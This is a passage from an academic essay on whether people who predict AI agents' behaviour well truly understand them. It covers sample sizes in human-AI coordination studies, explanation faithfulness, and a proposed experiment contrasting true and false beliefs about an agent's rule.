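The last row applies to the most interesting finding from Minecraft, where 17 experts and 13 novices seemed to respond in opposite ways. That study needed fewer people than the table suggests because everyone played in all three conditions. If people's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 people are enough to detect a medium difference. But people who have read an explanation still remember it when they later play without one, which makes the explanation look less useful than it is unless the agents in the two conditions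 really differ.

A null result is more informative when the sample is large. The tool-delivery experiment had 279 people, so if its three groups were equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations between any two. Its null result is decent evidence that the display had no medium-sized effect on the score.

### Whether understanding is more than working well together

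Better controls would settle many of these cases, but researchers also disagree about what the controls should test. On one view, understanding a partner just means being able to work with it across enough situations. Mayne and colleagues similarly count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Karvonen and colleagues also treat an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, and explicitly not about its internal computation. They point out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

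This view has a good reply to the shapes game. The listener with a false belief wins only while the levers have their original labels, so it can't work with the speaker across enough situations to count as understanding the speaker. We also judge human colleagues this way. Someone who can anticipate a colleague in every kind of project understands them well by ordinary standards, even if they know nothing about the colleague's brain.

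The other view holds that a true belief about the mechanism is valuable apart from the score, and that no score guarantees it. This was roughly why Andreas and colleagues preferred accurate translations to ones that scored well. In an invented version of Overcooked, an agent checks the pot and fetches an onion whenever there is room for one, and a green light comes on at exactly the same times. One person comes to believe that the agent checks the pot, and another that it follows the light. Both predict every move correctly and earn the same score. If the light breaks, the first person's predictions are still correct, but the second no longer expects the agent to fetch onions, though it still does.

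Defenders of the first view can answer that a broken light is just one more situation that a thorough test would have included. That is fair, but a researcher would have to know about the light to think of breaking it. Real systems have many such correlated factors, and an explanation that cites the wrong factor can yield perfect predictions until the correlation breaks.

There would be no dispute if identical behaviour always implied an identical mechanism. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It objects that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, to the same input. This makes any single prediction a poor test, but randomness doesn't account for most of the errors that Mayne and colleagues observed. They estimated that the best possible gain for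 somebody who always knew a model's most likely answer was 78% for one model and 91% for another, compared with about 35% for the explanations.

True beliefs can also matter when they don't affect the score. A bank employee might predict every decision of a lending system from a false explanation that mentions only income, without realizing that the system uses race. The applicants would still have a strong interest in knowing that it does. False explanations can be very reassuring. Buçinca and colleagues mention an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

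An experiment could test the practical part of the disagreement. Researchers would teach one group the agent's real rule and another a false rule that predicts the same moves, then train both until they scored equally well across many goals and kitchens. Then they would make a change neither group had practised for, such as breaking the light, or ask people to find a fault in the agent. If the two groups still did equally well over many such changes, true beliefs about the mechanism would seem to add little to people's ability to work with the agent. If the group with the true rule did better, even a broad set of good scores would have failed to measure something important. The result wouldn't settle whether applicants are owed the truth about a lending system, because that claim doesn't depend on anyone's score.

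Existing results don't clearly favour either side. The experiments in which belief and performance diverged count against treating one game's score as understanding, but both sides can accept that. Karvonen and colleagues' null result is weak evidence that information about a model's internals is of little use for predicting it, because the predictors almost never received an account of the mechanism. An automated check found that the verbalizer's descriptions explicitly connected cause and behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.
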